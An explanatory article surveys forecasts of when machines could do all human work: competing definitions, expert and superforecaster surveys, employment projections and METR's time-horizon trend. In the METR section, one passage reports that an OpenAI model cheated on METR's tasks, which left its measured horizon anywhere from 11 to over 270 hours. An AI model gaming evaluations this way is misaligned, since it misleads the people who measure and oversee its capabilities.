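# When AI and robots could do all the work humans do, and how a deliberate slowdown would change the date

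## What it means for machines to do all human work at scale

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters have estimated when it, or milestones close to it, could arrive, and their estimates range from a few years away to the next century. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, found that they also differ because people use similar words for different events.

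In a famous early forecast, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, takes the sentence from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. By either date, the twenty years had passed by 1985, and no machine had come close to doing all the work people can do.

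Muehlhauser also quotes the sentences that follow, which people rarely do. In them, Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would keep doing "economically". He expected people to keep work in rough and changeable surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some problem-solving and some face-to-face service. His reasoning relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it is more productive to give each worker the tasks at which that worker is relatively best, even if another worker is better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's 1960 essay had held up remarkably well. Simon's forecast about capability failed badly, but his forecast about employment in the same passage turned out roughly right. Simon's famous sentence doesn't include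 the price or number of the machines, so anyone who reads it as a forecast of the end of human work has to supply both.

### Four thresholds

Machines have to pass four thresholds before they do all human work, and they can stall at any of them.

The lowest threshold is capability, meaning that a machine somewhere can do the task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, used a threshold of this kind for single tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. A single, very expensive robot would meet this threshold.

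The machine must also do the task for no more than a person would charge. For software, the main running cost is inference, the computation a trained model performs each time it answers or acts. Robots add the costs of purchase, repairs and electricity.

Doing all human work also requires a large enough supply of machines. For desk work, that supply depends mostly on computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips, data centres and other hardware that companies use to develop and run AI. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) takes compute, and running each copy takes additional compute. Manual work also requires robots.

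The last threshold is deployment at scale, when machines do most of the work in an occupation. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in products and workflows, and when it affects society. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Their scheme has no separate stage for cost or for the number of machines. This omission matters little for software, which a company can distribute over the internet, but it matters a good deal for robots.

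Non-physical work is work a person could do entirely through a computer. One reason to consider it separately from physical work is that the two scale differently. Once a model can do a non-physical task cheaply, its owner can add copies as fast as the chip supply allows, while each increase in manual work requires another robot in a particular place.

An occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine that performs several of them leaves a different job, perhaps a smaller one. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Adam Ozimek describes the tablets on which restaurant customers order and pay. They arrived at 125 branches of the Chili's chain in 2013 and are now in thousands of restaurants, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek concludes that the waiter's job could in theory have been fully automated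 for over a decade. That goes too far, because the tablets only take orders and payments, and somebody still has to carry the plates.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, avoids counting tasks by asking what would happen to a sector's output if the people left. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says a sector reaches adequacy when machines could keep it going without people, however badly. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand still without operators. A sector reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer. Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of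 how long it will take.

### The definitions that forecasters use

Grace and colleagues asked respondents about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". For both milestones, respondents were told to ignore any aspect of the work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

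Respondents placed full automation of labour more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence, although the two targets look almost identical. If machines beat people at every task, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates are so far apart.

Even specialists mix up the terms. Sarma and colleagues write that the estimate for full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the instruction about feasibility rules that out. Elsewhere they use an older definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines only to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. This is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than any human.

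A third target comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is measured against human performance in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, also limits AGI to non-physical work, and adds that the AI must manage complex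 projects lasting months.

| Target | Work covered | Cost allowed | Machines in wide use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, manual tasks included | Below human cost | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, manual ones included | Below human cost | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human cost | Not required, but on sale |

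### Four occupations

Bookkeepers work almost entirely at a computer, so all three definitions cover their work. AGI as LEAP defines it could arrive while an AI bookkeeper still cost five times as much as a human, and an employer in no hurry would keep the human. The definition of high-level machine intelligence is met only once the AI is cheaper. After that, the supply of AI bookkeepers would depend on chips, since the work doesn't require robots, though firms would still take time to switch.

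LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't include plumbing, so the panel could agree that AGI exists while every plumber in the world was still at work. Full automation of labour does include it, and requires that a robot could be built to get under an unfamiliar sink, find the leak and fix it for less than a plumber charges. A sound, affordable design would meet that condition even if only a handful of the robots existed. Households would keep calling plumbers until factories had made many more.

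Hospital nursing mixes physical and non-physical work. Nurses write up notes and check prescriptions, but they also lift patients, place drips and notice when somebody looks worse than an hour ago. LEAP's definition covers only jobs that are primarily non-physical, so it excludes all of nursing, including the paperwork. If machines took on nine-tenths of a nurse's tasks, the hospital would still need a person on the ward at all hours for the remaining tenth, so it might cut fewer than nine-tenths of its nursing posts.

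People often want a priest or a live musician to be human. Grace and colleagues set that preference aside, so full automation of labour, as they define it, could arrive while every priest and live musician is still human. LEAP's two criteria make no such exception, so a panellist would have to decide whether a machine has "outperformed" a priest if it writes better sermons but the congregation refuses to hear them.

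### Work for which customers want a human

Ozimek argues that demand for human work of this kind will last long into the future. The player piano dates from 1895, and recorded music has been on sale for about as long, yet hotels and bars still pay pianists. More than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, the most since at least 1850. The concert company Live Nation drew a record 159 million people in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026). Ozimek adds that human service seems to be a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they grow richer, so the wealth that automation creates would pay for more of it. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) reports that the economist Alex Imas also expects richer consumers to keep up the demand for human labour.

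The example of musicians is weaker evidence than it seems. One reader of Ozimek's essay replied that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 but the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many per person. Ozimek concedes that the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs, and that factories make the vast majority of furniture even though craft fairs survive. Customers who prefer a human may still choose a machine if it is enough cheaper.

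Some objections to automation seem to persist even when machines are better and cheaper than people. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Friis and Riley had Americans rate 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and for less. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Only 12% stayed off-limits on moral grounds. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating clergy scored 5.91 and automating childcare workers 5.86, compared with 2.17 for file clerks. The sample was 2,357 adults, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. These are opinions about a hypothetical machine, and nobody in the study had to pay extra for a human.

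Ozimek's argument concerns demand and has no bearing on what machines can do. Player pianos could play the piano in 1895, but hotel bars still employ pianists because guests like to have a person there, and a better player piano would not change that. Such jobs therefore don't affect the date when machines *could* do all human work, though they matter a great deal for whether people will still have paid work afterwards.

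The reply is sound, but it leaves each forecaster to decide which work the question excludes. That is easy for jury service and harder for nursing. A survey respondent who thinks a human at the bedside is valuable in itself will exclude that part of nursing, and may give an earlier date than one who counts comforting patients among the tasks a robot must do.

*What will remain for people to do?*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists preference, moral judgement and comparative advantage as three limits on automation. Comparative advantage, Simon's old argument, is the only one of the three that does not depend on anyone wanting a human. While chips and robots are scarce, their owners will put them to the most valuable uses and leave the rest to people. As machines become plentiful, that work may pay very little. Ozimek accepts that competition with AI could push the value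 of many people's work below the lowest wage they would take.

### How to read a forecast

A median forecast is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Half of the probability lies later, so a forecaster whose median is 2050 can still see a serious chance that it won't happen until 2080. A group's median can be calculated in more than one way. LEAP reports the middle panellist's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. How far out the extreme answers lie affects that average but not the middle panellist's answer.

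A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists; if they do, the middle year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. It would be a mistake to quote 2050 as the panel's even-odds date. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because it combines middle answers to separate questions.)

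The dates for high-level machine intelligence are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but did not give this instruction for full automation of labour. A respondent could reasonably count a government-ordered halt to AI research as such a disruption, and would then have given a date assuming no government orders one.

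## What surveys and forecasters predict

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was the largest of AI researchers up to then, and all respondents had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. Combined, they estimated a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimates for when machines could take over every occupation were later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

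### Why the two dates are so far apart

The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so the latest figure of nearly seventy years is not an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing among them. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording or context of the questions changed the answers. Respondents may instead have thought the two events less closely connected than they seem. The questions also appeared in different contexts. Before dating full automation of labour, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking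 about "every task" in the abstract.

The assumption that science would continue without disruption, which applied only to the question about tasks, probably explains less of the gap between the two dates. A respondent who answered 2047 with that assumption would have to expect decades of disruption to answer 2116 without it.

Averaging may also widen the gap. The two 10% dates are only ten years apart, so most of the difference lies in the later part of the curves. If, hypothetically, four in ten respondents saw almost no chance of full automation before 2200, the average could reach 50% before then only once the other six were about 83% sure (0.5 ÷ 0.6). That may be long after each of the six first thinks full automation more likely than not. Averaging could therefore produce a date like 2116 even if hardly any respondents would give that date themselves.

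Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with 2116, the median date for full automation of labour. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. If high-level machine intelligence came in 2047, AI would be more likely than not to reach that level by 2077, almost forty years before 2116. Respondents also estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. At the same pace, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 more years, until about 2042.

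The 2047 date is also uncertain. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching each milestone by set years, and the other half named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first method gave a date of 2057 for high-level machine intelligence, and the second gave 2040. The date also changes between survey rounds. From 2022 to 2023 it moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved an average of one year earlier. Both of the large shifts were statistically significant, but they followed the release of ChatGPT, and respondents seem to have changed their general outlook on AI much more than their views of particular tasks.

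The 2047 date is still more useful for estimating the effect of a deliberate slowdown, because it assumes no disruption. The forecast for full automation of labour doesn't make that assumption, so it may already include some delay, and adding a slowdown to it could count the same delay twice.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel introduced in the last section, asked about AGI more recently, in April and May 2026. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier.

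| Who answered | Event | Early date | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation automatable | 10% by 2037 | 2116 | None stated |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 25% by 2039 | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
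| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Not given | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This forecast is cautious, because LEAP's definition of AGI excludes manual work and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. AGI in that sense should arrive well before machines that beat people at every task, yet the experts' median is three years later than the 2023 median for such machines. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its members could allow for disruption. They were also predicting whether their fellow panellists would judge that AGI had arrived, which is not quite the same as predicting its arrival.

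A blogger writing as titotal criticised that last feature in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. For one question in the first wave, panellists estimated what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

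The two numbers can differ widely. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly report it 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The actual question was even further removed from the forecaster's belief, because it asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

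The institute corrected its wording but defended the method. A forecast about "rapid progress" can't be scored without an agreed way to decide whether it happened, and Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, argued that the panel's collective view is a better standard than the view of any one stubborn expert. titotal accepted that questions need to be scorable, and proposed also asking experts directly what they believe.

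The AGI question in the 2026 wave has a similar weakness, although it does ask for a probability. An expert who thinks AGI will arrive in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. Such arguments are easy to start because the definition requires the system to outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a sceptic needs only one exception. The panel might also declare AGI too early. 2050 is probably a little later than the experts' own date for the technology, though the published answers don't show by how much. A vote in 2050 is also unlikely, since Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes LEAP as a three-year project.

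The panel's expectations have been rising. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later wave, experts gave a 35% probability to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Machines that could do all human work would presumably belong in those top two levels, so the panel considers an impact of that size by 2040 a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

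Panellists also expect governments to intervene. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the next wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Soon after that wave closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet the forecast question's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. Restricting one release might delay AGI very little, but forecasters who expect such measures have presumably factored some of the delay into their AGI dates.

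### Forecasts of jobs

Forecasts of employment depend on both what machines will be able to do and how much employers will use them, and they are much more conservative than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to consider three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if the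 machine can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human.

Economists gave the slow scenario an average chance of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They also forecast labour force participation, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. Their median forecast if progress is slow was 61.5% for 2030 and 59.2% for 2050. If progress is rapid, it was 59.3% for 2030 and 55.0% for 2050. The moderate scenario falls in between, since every group expected faster progress to mean lower participation. Across all scenarios, the economists expected 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050.

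In the rapid scenario, the economists expected more than half of adults to still be working or looking for work twenty years after machines became better than people at most tasks. They put unemployment at about 6% of the labour force. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, and the rest mainly to an ageing population. The economists expected skilled trades and industrial work to shrink to 8% of the labour force in that scenario, and care and service work to grow to 57%. To explain why advanced AI would change the economy only modestly, they most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread.

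There is considerable uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 in the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. The sample is also small. The team contacted 4,866 experts and kept usable answers from 121, although weighting the economists' answers to match the group invited made little difference to the results.

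Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with LEAP's question, also argued in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that offering it as the minimum pushes every answer towards faster progress. Bouchard's evidence came mostly from household robots. At the end of 2025, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots expected one in about 2035. The criticism is fair for robots but less convincing for software, where forecasters have tended to underestimate progress.

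Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If that is right, experts could agree on the year AGI will arrive and still be decades apart on when most people will stop working.

On Metaculus, a forecasting site anyone can join, the median forecast in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is for American employment to be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over a decade without treating AI as a major force, so the two forecasts differ by around seven percentage points by 2035. Metaculus forecasters also expect the working week to shorten by about two hours, so some of the lost work would not appear as lost jobs.

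These numbers, too, include the possibility of a slowdown. One professional forecaster on the site wrote that a backlash might lead to a pause, which would keep unemployment normal. Others expected AI to replace workers only over several years, as new companies built around it displaced older ones. For manual jobs, they also considered the supply of machines. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, the forecaster Yann Riviere pointed out that removing seven million such jobs would take a great many robots.

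### What company leaders have predicted

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, as quoted by titotal, summarised their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Karger and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If unemployment rose to those levels from 4% and the labour force stayed the same size, employment would fall by 6–17%. The Metaculus median for 2030 is a fall of half a percent. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei described a possibility and the Metaculus figure is a median, but they imply very different expectations.

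AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent AI predictions by September 2026, and only one was right. It was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Among the four that were wrong, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was an older prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about the end of radiologists.

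*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress and gives a more favourable assessment. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. This is compatible with the Ledger's verdict, because the Ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest claims and marks a prediction wrong whether the event came a few months late or never came. If leaders' three-year forecasts slipped in the same proportion, the predicted events would take three to nine years. But 18 months is too short a record to show whether errors grow that way, and it can't test a claim about all human work.

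### Who has been right so far

Most other groups have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most over those 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics attacked it as hype, but it also turned out too cautious about 2026.

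In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the institute, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Their accuracy differed more on AI questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists 8.6%, according to posts by the institute. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the AI outcomes that occurred, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

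Those averages exaggerate the error somewhat because they cover only things that happened, and any forecaster looks too cautious when the things that didn't happen are left out. Still, if a group gives outcomes a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should occur. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH (a set of competition problems), MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages).

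LEAP's experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In late 2025 they predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because this version of the test had only 15 problems and the model solved five. According to a note beneath the post, earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

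The panel's forecasts were closer on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The same experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028 and the public in 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had instead expected slower progress than the experts.

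AI systems may soon make better forecasts of this kind than people do. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is not yet known whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as how a slowdown would change the date of full automation. That forecast also covers decades, and no human or AI forecaster has a scored record on AI over so long a period.

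All these specific misses concern software. The evidence on physical work is thinner and points the other way. When Grace and colleagues compared their survey rounds, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date for automating AI researchers. These are revised opinions, not forecasts checked against outcomes, and they were not confined to manual work, since the dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks in the 2016 survey also moved later. But AI has since done many desk tasks earlier than forecast, and robots have no comparable record. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, as Wladawsky-Berger reports, and the public expects 12%, even though driving is among the physical jobs that companies have spent longest trying to automate.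 The record therefore supports moving forecasts earlier for desk work, but gives little reason to do so for jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

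## How close AI is to doing all computer-based work

AI systems can now finish some computer tasks that would take a skilled person days. How close that brings them to doing all non-physical work depends on how much ordinary jobs resemble the tasks used to test them. By November 2026 the leading models had reached about a week of human work on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress, but they did much worse on assignments from AI companies' own staff.

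### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

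Each AI attempts every task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that traces how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and a 99% horizon of only 24 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

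The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks a model always gets right could hand those over with some confidence.

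METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer or new hire would be. An employee who already knows the project would often need less time, so a 40-hour task on METR's scale may take that employee well under a week.

### The newest figures

METR's tests had become too easy by early 2026, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new set with much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an older estimate of a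 doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Even specialists did not expect growth this fast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, a full working week. By March, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

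The horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests then contained so few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 took people 16 hours or more. Cheating also made it harder to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The new tests are longer, but how long they take people is mostly estimated.

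The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all the horizons by the same proportion doesn't affect their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

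### From a week to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, or roughly 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so the horizon has to double about 2.1 times to grow from a working week to a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes seven and a half months, until July 2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it takes a little over fourteen months, until early 2028.

That figure is for tasks at which the AI fails half the time, and for the kind of task METR uses. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google had published on the work their own staff give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) put the horizon for an 80% success rate on this real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The same models' estimated horizons on METR's scale were about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times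 longer. Those estimates come from converting the models' scores on other benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements.

The table applies the two doubling times to three starting points, counting from November 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed to reach a month | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (50% success, METR's tasks) | 2.1 | July 2027 | Early 2028 |
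| 9 hours (80% success, estimate for METR's tasks) | 4.2 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 16 minutes (80% success, OpenAI's real work) | 9.3 | Late summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The dates are almost five years apart, and the choice of starting point affects them more than the growth rate does. Naam would consider even the last row optimistic, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. But people tend to give an assistant harder work as it improves, so its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam's post addresses. Four months of data from one company is also a short record for predicting the next five years.

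All the dates depend on the horizon continuing to double at a constant rate. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Slower growth in computing power could still cause one, but AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time.

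A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which supports using the trend for today's models. Hardly any of the tasks were as long as a week, though, so they can't show whether the pattern holds for month-long tasks.

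It is also unclear what time horizon would be long enough. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project previously used time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that they did not know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

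### Work without a clear score

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included a few tasks whose results are hard to check. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

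AI models are getting better at work that requires judgement. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few tasks to calculate a doubling time, so nobody can yet extrapolate progress on judgement as they do for software. METR researcher Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

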